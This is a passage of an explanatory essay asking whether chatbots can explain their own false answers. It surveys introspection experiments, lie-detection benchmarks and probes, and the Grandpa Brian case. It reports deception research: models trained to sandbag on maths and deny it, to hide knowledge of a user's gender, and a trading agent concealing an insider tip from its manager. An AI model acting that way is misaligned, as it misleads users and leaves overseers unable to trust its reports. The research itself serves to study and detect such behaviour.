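| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping far more than any other model. In the passages Lee read, these mentions were criticisms of its own reasoning. It began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Across all six models, only four of the 603 explanations attributed the fault to the text or the set-up.

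Lee writes that the model that names the bias most fluently is also the one "most governed by it". That is a little too strong, because Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o did not do much better than DeepSeek V4, yet they almost never mentioned stereotyping. It is also hard to compare the best and worst models, because a model that had matched the answers correctly had less to criticise. The three weakest models are fairer to compare, since they made similar numbers of mistakes. They described those mistakes very differently, so the amount of self-criticism seems to reflect each model's way of writing more than the quality of its judgement.

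DeepSeek V4's explanation may have been correct. The model's errors fit the stereotype that formal writing comes from older people. But by then the conversation contained the three texts, the model's guesses and the true ages, and anyone with that information could have given the same explanation. So an explanation can be accurate without being a report of what happened inside the model.

The study is limited because it used only three texts and had a program count words in the explanations instead of having people judge what they meant. The signed originals have since been lost, so nobody can check the ages again. Each session was separate, so the study can't show whether a model would do better on a new set of texts just after criticising itself. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggests that self-criticism often doesn't help in everyday use,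 where a chatbot may agree that it made an error and then make another.

In technical work, too, a language model can succeed at a task but explain it wrongly, or explain it correctly and still fail. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models adjust the settings of two kinds of software and explain why each change should help. When they tuned a compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, their changes worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. When they tuned the training of a machine-learning system, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their changes worked. The explanations were coherent in both cases, so a user couldn't tell from their coherence which problem they had. These experiments tested explanations of software, though, not of the model's own internal state.

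### Planting a concept in a model's activity

Models may still have some real access to their internal states, at least occasionally. Conversation alone is a poor way to find out, because models have learned from a great deal of writing in which people describe their own thoughts. To avoid this problem, Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's internal state and asked whether it detected the change.

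Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

- The model's description of its state is accurate.
- The description depends on that state, so that a different state would lead to a different description.
- The model does not infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
- The model has an internal representation of the fact that it is in that state, instead of simply an urge to say a certain word.

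A chatbot that says it is a "transformer-based language model" can meet the first condition and fail the second, because its developer may have trained it to say so. The same is true of a chatbot that learned its maker's name through identity training.

The experiment uses activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the activations when the model read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added that pattern to the model's activations during a different conversation:

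h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation at one layer of the network, v is the pattern for the concept, and α sets the pattern's strength. Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed something, named the right concept and replied coherently. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released models he tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials.

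The absence of false alarms is more impressive, because it means that in this setting a "yes" from Opus 4.1 was good evidence that someone had interfered with its activations. A "no" was much weaker evidence that nobody had, because the model often missed an injection. In one trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, then added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey also checked whether the injected patterns simply made the model say "yes" more often. They did not increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions where the right answer was "no".

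Another test comes closer to asking a chatbot why it said something. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for bread to the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, and not just on the transcript. The test also shows that a model can be misled into claiming a word it did not choose.

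These results are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. When the question was simply "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no mention of injected thoughts, only two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection. Even the successful replies contained details that nobody could check. After an injection of "constellations", for instance, the model wrote of Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly". Lindsey warns that the model may have confabulated such details.

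### What the models notice

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, whose internal workings outsiders can study. At the best layer, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did so in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one. But at every layer, the models named the right concept in fewer than 14% of trials.

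Qwen's and Llama's wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Both models seem to have detected something unusual and then filled in a common, concrete word. A reader who saw only the reply could not tell that the report of something unusual had some basis but the word named had none.

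An injection could also lead Qwen to make plainly false claims. With settings that produced a strong detection effect, in 29% of trials it said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain the whole result. But the false claims do suggest that some of the apparent detections were not real.

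*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how the model detects an injection. In Google's Gemma3-27B, one group of features normally makes the model answer "no". A second group responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the first, which lets the model answer "yes". Similarly, a familiar name can suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining to answer. Different features were mainly responsible for naming the concept, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can notice an injection without identifying it.

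The ability seems to come from post-training. The pretrained version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 42% of trials, whether or not there was one. Another model first detected injections without false alarms after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Post-training also seems to hide some of this ability. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's internal activity that drives refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A chatbot's statement that it can't observe its own processing may therefore reflect what it was trained to say, so that statement needs evidence as much as a claim to have panicked does.

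The results also depend heavily on wording. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether models could detect earlier injections. Giving a Llama model a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, but a similar document raised a Qwen model's accuracy.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether detecting an injection is introspection. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had changed its activations, so a correct answer can't show which of the two the model had detected. They separated the two by adding trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference.

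This suggests that the models detect something unusual without identifying its source. A simple rule could do the same. Singh and colleagues describe one that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. This rule could be very accurate without representing anything about its own state.

They also found a problem in earlier studies that had asked models to predict labels based on their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels about as well as the models did, so the models could have succeeded without access to their internal states.

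The disagreement is partly about the word "introspection". Lindsey uses it for reports that depend on an internal state in the right way, and says he has not directly shown that his fourth condition is met. Singh and colleagues reserve it for a system that represents its own representations. Under either definition, the experiments give little support to a chatbot's explanation of a hallucination. Experimenters inject a concept from outside, whereas a chatbot that invents a nonprofit is probably writing as it normally does, so a mechanism that detects unusual activity might find nothing.

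### Predicting their own answers

Some self-reports are predictions of what a model will do, so researchers can check them against what it then does. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to predict a particular word of their next reply without writing the reply first. In another task, a model predicted which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length.

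The models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. This is some evidence that they have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the models tested named the right word in only about 38 to 60% of cases.

A model might predict its own answer by starting to work it out and reading off the result. Singh and colleagues make this point about an earlier study of self-prediction. Such a model has real information about its own behaviour, but it needs neither a separate ability to observe itself nor knowledge of the reasons for its answer. Similarly, someone can correctly predict that they will order coffee tomorrow and still be wrong about why.

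*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests reasons directly by asking models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. If the edit does change the decision, the model has correctly identified something it relies on. Larger models did this better, so the very low rates in Eftekharizadeh's small models are a poor guide to what the largest ones can do.

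The study also found that an explanation can become more convincing but less accurate. When the prompt guided the models with a rationale, their edits were smaller and closer to what people would have chosen, but those edits changed the models' decisions less often. A user who judges an explanation by how sensible it sounds could therefore prefer the less accurate one.

### Training models to explain themselves

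If models don't explain themselves reliably by default, developers could train them to do so. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions like "If the cue were removed, how would the assistant's answer change?" A cue might be a hint that the answer to a multiple-choice question is A. The researchers knew the right explanation because they had run the model with and without the hint.

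This method has an obvious weakness. Training changes the model, so explanations that were right for the original version may be wrong for the new one. To limit this, Guo and colleagues trained the model to reduce

explanation error + λ × change in behaviour

The first term measures how badly the model reproduces the correct explanations of its original behaviour. The second measures how far its ordinary answers have moved from the original ones, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

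The model still changed somewhat, and its explanations changed with it. Cases where the original and new models behaved differently are useful because the explanation can match only one of them. It matched the new behaviour in 79% of these cases for questions with hints, 82% for judgements about personal disputes, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request, even though the training examples had described only the old behaviour. Without the second term, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

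Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity from one prompt to another. Copies that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the answer and the explanation share some processing, a connection that Eftekharizadeh could not establish in untrained models. However, the correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the second term, so some of the correlation may not depend on accurate self-explanation.

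This is the best evidence that a chatbot could learn to give useful reports about its own behaviour, but it covers only a narrow kind of report. The question is about what would happen without a particular cue, while a user who asks "Why did you say that?" usually has no cue in mind. The right training example for an invented name is also unclear, because there may be no single part of the prompt whose removal would have prevented it. The researchers do not claim that the models have complete access to their internal processing.

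Developers can also try to read a model's internal state without asking the chatbot. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use one copy of a model to turn an activation into an English description and another to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy closely reconstruct the original activation.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this rewards a description for identifying a state, whether or not it is right about what the state does. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers used an edited description to try to make a model end a line of verse with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", and succeeded about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that results like this show a causal connection between a state and the output, but deny that they prove the description's wording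 correct, for example that the state is a "belief". The developers also list confabulation as a limitation of the method, so its descriptions need checking too.

### How people explain their own choices

People also give false reasons for what they do without knowing it, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in a 1977 paper. In one of their demonstrations, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality and denied that position had mattered. Like the models that Eftekharizadeh misled with an expert's opinion, the shoppers gave a reasonable explanation that left out the cause the experimenters had found.

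In later experiments on choice blindness, an experimenter asks someone to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly hands them the other photograph and asks why they chose it. Many people miss the switch and explain why they preferred the face they had rejected. Lindsey's test with the word "bread" has a similar structure, but the model normally disowned the planted word and accepted it only after he also changed its activations.

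Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up the details. The comparison helps explain why a confidently stated reason is weak evidence, whether it comes from a person or a machine. People may still be more reliable, since someone asked about a choice may also remember what they saw, did and planned.

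### Which self-reports have some support

The evidence supports some kinds of self-report much better than others.

| What the chatbot reports | Support |
|---|---|
| Something unusual is happening in its processing | Some, when the conversation has told it that researchers may interfere. Its description of what is unusual is often wrong. |
| What it would answer to a question | Some. Models tend to predict themselves better than other models predict them. |
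| Whether its answer would change without a particular hint | Some, after training for this kind of question. Larger models also do better without it. |
| How confident it is | Mixed, and dependent on the model. |
| What it felt or wanted when it gave a false answer | None beyond the chatbot's own words in the Replit and Grandpa Brian cases. |
| Who built it or why a company acted | None from introspection, because these are facts about the outside world. |

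In Lee's study, stated confidence rose with accuracy for only one of the six models, and only slightly. For three of them, it was higher when they were wrong, so a chatbot's high confidence shouldn't reassure a user much. But low stated confidence is a useful warning that an answer can't be trusted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*.

Models can sometimes report an injected concept or predict their own answers, but none of the experiments has shown that a model can correctly name the cause of an invented fact. Users can't check a chatbot's explanation either, because they can't see its activations. *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, Ethan Mollick's guide in One Useful Thing, warns that anyone who asks a chatbot about itself is starting "a creative writing exercise". This is now too strong as a general statement, but it is still good advice for someone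 who asks an ordinary chatbot why it said something false.

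## How can a confabulation be told from a lie?

A chatbot's confession that it lied doesn't prove that it did, because the chatbot may have made up the confession too. The false answer often doesn't show whether the chatbot lied either. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to invent academic references when it answered questions about AI safety, and to deny this when asked. The model openly discussed the hidden behaviour in the reasoning it wrote before each reply. An ordinary chatbot can produce the same kind of reference by mistake, so someone who reads only the reply can't tell whether it was a lie or a mistake.

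### What counts as a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie, as philosophers usually do, as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is meant to be believed.

Whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker's intent, not on whether the statement is true. Someone who sincerely repeats a mistake is being honest, and someone who tries to mislead may say something true by accident.

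To test a model, researchers have to replace each part of the definition with something they can observe. Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. They compare that answer with its answers when it has some reason to respond differently.

Intention is harder to measure. Ren and colleagues write scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead, but they do not separately check whether the model intends to mislead. Cooney and colleagues leave intention out and count any false statement that the model believes to be false as a lie.

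A model that gives a false answer on purpose may not be trying to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a test in which a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a weapon, and asks for only the letter of the answer. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then told the user the error was deliberate. A speaker who reveals a falsehood at once is probably not trying to make anyone believe it, although Smith and colleagues note that the model might have been trying to deceive and done it badly.

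### Whether models have beliefs and intentions

If language models have no beliefs, they can't lie. Some critics rule out mental abilities such as belief from the start because models have no body, no agency and no contact with the world their words describe. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) calls this position "axiomatic rejection". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) quotes a related argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences.

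The opposing view defines a belief by what it does. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a system meeting such a functional definition has a real mental state, though a thinner one than a person's.

Some evidence supports this view. Ren and colleagues cite a model that was trained on moves from the board game Othello and kept an internal representation of the board. They also cite research in which models that had stored a fact used it across many prompts. In their own tests, larger models answered related questions consistently more often than smaller ones. This view is compatible with models predicting text, since representing facts may be part of how they predict it well.

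The better objection comes from Smith and colleagues, who accept the functional definition but find it hard to apply because one added sentence can change what a model treats as true. They also point out that we usually work out an animal's beliefs from its actions and its goals. If we know a dog wants food, we can tell where it thinks the food is from where it looks. Nobody is sure what goals a language model has, if any, and a chatbot that only talks may contradict itself without ever doing anything that shows which statement it believes.

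So it makes sense to say a model believes something when it uses the same information in many situations, as most models do with the capital of France. There is much less reason to say this about a detail that appears in one conversation, such as the name of Brian's nonprofit. Claims about what a model intended have weaker support than claims about what it believes, because they depend on its goals as well as its beliefs.

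### Repeating the question in fresh conversations

If a chatbot gives a different answer each time someone asks the same question in a new conversation, it probably has no settled belief for its answers to contradict. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement. They use "confabulation" for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the claims change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in generation. This is narrower than the usual sense of a false account that fills a gap, since a person can give the same false account every time.

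In one of their examples, a model was asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

The method samples ten answers to a question and uses a language model to sort them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In the simplest version, if pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

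SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

When ten answers to the same question are grouped by meaning, their entropy is 0 if all ten mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ. A high value means the answer may be arbitrary.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models, using five sets of questions. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while a version that compared exact wording instead of meaning averaged 0.69. The method also helped identify false claims in GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little written about them online.

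The method can wrongly flag a correct answer, as it did when a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, and the method treated these as different meanings.

A bigger limitation is that stable answers can have several causes. A model can repeat an error from its training text, a line from its system prompt, or the same lie, and the entropy will be low in every case. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address models that mislead users systematically.

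Varying answers don't rule out a lie either. A person who gives every caller a different false address knows they are all invented. Similarly, a model might represent internally that it lacks information about who built it and still state a name as fact. Repeating the question shows that the name is arbitrary, but not whether the model represented that it lacked this information.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) repeatedly showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every conversation was identical up to that point, so any choice already made would have been the same in all of them. But when he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

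When the conversation stated the secret choice, the models gave it a probability of about 99.9%, so they could keep a secret choice when there was one. In the first version, they reported a choice they had never made, which looks much more like confabulation than lying. A user who heard "7" from a chatbot and then "3" might well have concluded that it was hiding something.

### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

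Researchers can also look for a lie by comparing what a model says when nothing is at stake with what it says when a falsehood would be useful. Ren and colleagues built MASK, a test with about 1,500 examples, to find conflicts between the two. Each example concerns a fact that researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate a fact, such as a request for help with a press statement. It also answers three neutral questions about the same fact. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, two more questions ask about it indirectly to check whether the model's belief is consistent. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. If the model evades the question under pressure or has no consistent belief, MASK does not count its reply as a lie.

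*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure that MASK uses. One of them, "Doubling Down", tests whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already produced, a situation similar to a reporter questioning a chatbot's story.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. The highest rate of lying they list is 63% of examples, for Grok 2. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may lie at different rates.

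The results suggest that MASK measures something other than ignorance. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate on the neutral questions (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). If the falsehoods had come from missing knowledge, the more accurate models should have produced fewer of them.

After removing the pressure, the researchers also asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the labels but is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because GPT-4o could read its earlier statement when it answered.

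The main weakness is that some of the prompts read like fiction. In one, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice before saying everything was secure. MASK would count this as dishonest. But an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying, and Gemini may have been writing a scene.

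When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. Gemini may have recognized that the prompts were artificial only because it was asked about them, so this doesn't prove that it had recognized this while answering them. Still, the result means that a MASK score is better evidence that a model will say false things under pressure than that any particular statement was a lie.

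### Looking for an internal signal

If a model represents a statement as false while writing it, its internal activity might show this even when the reply does not. The usual tool for checking is a probe, a small program that learns to classify recordings of a model's activity as honest or dishonest. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than guessing on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were right 70 to 80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and over 90% on versions of these larger models trained to reason.

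In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) both read and changed a model's activity. They chose questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered falsely less than 10% of the time when asked plainly, but more than 90% of the time when told to lie. They then switched off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. After that, even when told to lie, the model gave false answers only about as often as it made ordinary mistakes.

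In a longer example, a model told to make up an untrue answer about Jeff Bezos described a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 of its attention heads switched off, it described the founder of Amazon. The right answer was evidently available to the model all along, so a lack of information can't explain the false one.

It is less clear that the researchers found a mechanism for lying. The heads may help the model follow an instruction to give a false answer, in which case switching them off would make it stop following that instruction. A model that gives a false answer because the user asked for one isn't deceiving that user.

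Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors also work on models that lie because of their training. They first had to establish that such models were lying, because a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn to produce the sentence automatically. They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning, each with a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. They kept only the responses in which the reasoning gave a clear sign that the model believed the opposite of what it said.

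The table compares three detectors on these models and on the original models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it does not flag, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Internal activity during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
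| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model favours "yes" or "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Did-You-Lie probe uses the model's internal activity as it answers a follow-up question, regardless of whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The question can therefore provide some information even when nobody trusts the reply. But a score of 0.65 is far too low to determine whether a particular statement was a lie.

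A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It did well partly because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose that 10 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are lies, and that a detector catches 90% of lies and clears 90% of honest answers. It would flag 9 lies and 99 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in 12 would be a lie.

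### Changing what the falsehood would achieve

Lies have a purpose, so whether a speaker tells one should depend on what it would achieve. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that its owner has been misled, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit becomes the more likely explanation.

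Shkolnikov tried something similar with language models, using a scenario from an earlier experiment with GPT-4. The model plays a trading system called Alpha, which receives a secret tip about a merger and trades on it. It then reports to a manager, Amy, who asks whether it had non-public information. In one version, Amy doesn't know what the trade was based on. In the other, she has already learned about the tip, so a false denial can't mislead her.

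He measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before it chose a word. The preference was stronger when Amy did not already know, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. We would expect this if the models gave that answer partly because it could mislead her.

The size of the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the wording was positive, but only 8 and 1 when it was negative. He warns against quoting the averages without mentioning this difference.

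He also told Alpha to maximise returns, and varied whether concealment would keep the profits or lose them. If the models had been pursuing profit, this instruction should have made them conceal less when concealment would lose the profits. Instead, they concealed slightly more, by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. The models may have been playing a profit-driven trader as a character who hides things, without working out which choice would be profitable. But this result is weak evidence, because checks on whether the models had understood the payoffs fell below his standard.

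If incentives change a model's answers, that also doesn't show where the aim to deceive came from. Shkolnikov gave the models a goal and circumstances that favoured secrecy. When he also supplied the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis, concealment rose by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. A model may follow a deceptive plan that somebody else wrote, which still harms the person it misleads.

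The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers two models. Still, its comparison of what Amy knows tests the last condition for a lie more directly than the other tests do, because it changes what the hearer could come to believe.

### Models that deny their own behaviour

The clearest known cases of a model misstating its own behaviour come from models that Cooney and colleagues trained. When one of them translated a sentence into French, it noted in its reasoning that the user was female, so it used feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew this but should deny it, then replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

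Here the model's behaviour contradicts what it says, and Smith and colleagues find this kind of evidence lacking in ordinary conversation. The belief also affected tasks outside the training examples. When gender was relevant to a new task, models of this type assumed the gender they had been trained on in 60% of cases for one version of Qwen and 78% for a later one. Other models learned to do badly on maths questions asked in English and to deny doing so. They reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

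These experiments show that a model can say something false about itself while internally representing the truth. They don't show how often ordinary chatbots do this, because the researchers trained the models both to show the behaviour and to deny it.

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) found that AI agents' internal states differed according to whether they would later act honestly or deceptively, before they had said or done anything deceptive. The difference became easier to detect as the agents worked, and changing those states made later behaviour more honest. This is evidence that some deception is more than an unlucky choice of words at the end, but the states might represent either an intention to deceive or just the kind of situation in which deception is likely.

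### Cases that are neither clearly one nor the other

A persona makes it hard to compare what a model says with what it believes, because the instructions that create the persona may also change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, the model almost always gave its real name again when told that it could stop role-playing.

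Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was simply following its system prompt, because a prompt telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the prompt without "pretend" changed what Gemini believed about itself. If they are right, its statement "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. A persona can still mislead users who don't know they are reading fiction, and the operator's responsibility for that does not depend on whether the model lied.

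A model can also answer a question wrongly even when it has the information to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected most of its own false reasoning steps when shown them in a new conversation. If a lie is any statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, these false steps look like lies, but nothing suggests that GPT-4 gained anything by saying, for example, that 9677 was divisible by 13.

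Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, treat a similar inconsistency as a possible sign of deception. They gave 16 models lists of who could contact whom, and asked whether a message could get from one person to another. Some chains were complete and others had a missing link. They then asked a simpler question about the missing link. Their deceptive behaviour score is

δ = P(wrong on the long question and right on the short one)

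A second score looks for a consistent preference:

ρ = ln [P(correct "yes" on complete chains) / P(correct "no" on broken chains)]

For example, a model that answered 90% of complete chains and 45% of broken ones correctly would have a ρ of 0.69, while a model with no preference would have a ρ of 0. The full versions also average over reversed wordings, so that a habit of saying "yes" does not affect the scores. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is enough alone, but regard high values of both as strong evidence of deception. In most models, the two scores rose together as the questions got harder.

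A model that tends to assume a long chain is complete could produce the same results. It would make most of its mistakes on broken chains, make more mistakes as the chains got longer, and answer correctly when a short question pointed at the gap. Shkolnikov also objects that nobody has shown what a model would gain by misleading the user about these invented contacts.

Chance can produce a falsehood too, because generation is partly random and a model sometimes gives an answer it scored lower. Shkolnikov showed his two models, Gemma and Qwen, an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. The settings allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one reply in five was false, even when the model's own scores favoured the true answer.

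Finally, a model may be indifferent to truth, which some philosophers call "bullshit". It would say whatever fitted the conversation, true or not. Its answers might vary between conversations, as an ignorant model's might. One way to tell the two apart is to supply reliable information and see whether the model uses it. In Tran's experiments, supplying the right answer corrected most of a model's persistent errors, but models also often adopted wrong answers from users, so a fair test would have to supply both right and wrong answers.

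### Four of Brian's statements

No published study has applied these tests to Grandpa Brian. The table is the author's own analysis of what each test would require for four of the statements Morrow reported.

| Brian's statement | Fresh conversations | Neutral question, then pressure | Internal signal | Changed incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its creators interviewed 100 retirees through "Seniors Share Wisdom". | Many new chats asking who created Brian. A different organisation each time would suggest invention. | The same model without the persona, asked what it knows about the nonprofit. | Recordings of its activity as it wrote the name, and a detector proven on that model. | Versions in which the user already knows how Meta built Brian. |
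| It gave a false answer in order to convey "diversity and representation". | Many replies to Morrow's question, all from the same point in the chat. | A neutral question about what led to the false answer, though no outside record could confirm the reply. | Recordings from the original false answer as well as from the explanation. | Versions in which the user would accept or reject this excuse. |
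| Meta created it partly for profit. | Many chats, with and without the word "profit" in the question. | The same model without the persona, asked what it knows about Meta's reasons. | Recordings from this reply, and a detector proven on that model. | Versions in which criticism of Meta would please or annoy the user. |
| It first appeared on Instagram in 2020. | Many new chats asking for the date. | The same model without the persona, asked when Meta launched the character. | Recordings from this reply, and a detector proven on that model. | Some advantage in saying 2020 instead of 2023. The transcript suggests none. |

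The published transcript can't settle any of the four. It covers one conversation, with the persona in place throughout, and includes neither Meta's instructions nor any record of the model's activity. Brian later contradicted its story about the nonprofit, but only after Morrow challenged it, so it may have been conceding to her rather than revealing a belief it had hidden. Meta has removed the character, and only Meta could run the tests, if it kept the model and the instructions.

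The statement about profit may well be true, but under the definition that Ren and colleagues use, it would still be a lie if the model represented Meta's motives differently. It is more likely that the model had no information about them.

The model's instructions would be the most useful missing evidence about the nonprofit and the launch date. If they described the nonprofit as part of a fictional backstory, or gave the real launch date, the model had information that contradicted its answer to Morrow. It could then have been lying, but it could also have been playing its part or made a mistake. If the instructions contained neither detail, the model probably had no contrary information, and confabulation would be the better description.

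## How have developers and reporters used the word "hallucination"?

Companies and reporters usually describe a chatbot's false answers without testing whether it was lying. Most call these answers "hallucinations", a term computer scientists were already using more than forty years before Morrow questioned Grandpa Brian. Over that time, it has meant a program finding something in a text that wasn't there, detail deliberately added to a picture, a translation unrelated to its original, and a confident false statement.

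In 1982, "hallucination" was already a complaint about text, although a common account has the word starting out as praise and becoming a complaint later. Ziwei Ji and colleagues give this account in a research survey quoted in *Hallucination vs Confabulation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. They trace the term to a computer vision paper by Baker and Kanade, published after 1982, where it had "more positive meanings", and say that later researchers applied it to errors. This is roughly what happened in work on images.

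### A fault in reading, and a feature in pictures

John Tait's 1982 Cambridge dissertation, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, described a program that summarised short texts by using predictions about what texts on a given topic usually contain. An earlier program, FRUMP, had also relied on such expectations, which sometimes caused errors. *Why "Hallucination"?*, Joshua Pearson's 2024 history of the term, quotes Tait's name for the problem, "the hallucination of matches". FRUMP in effect saw "a text which fits its expectations, regardless of what the input text actually says".

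Tait was most bothered that FRUMP gave no sign of having had trouble. He thought such a program would probably do better to produce nothing and report that it could not process the text. Kalai and colleagues made much the same case for abstaining in 2025.

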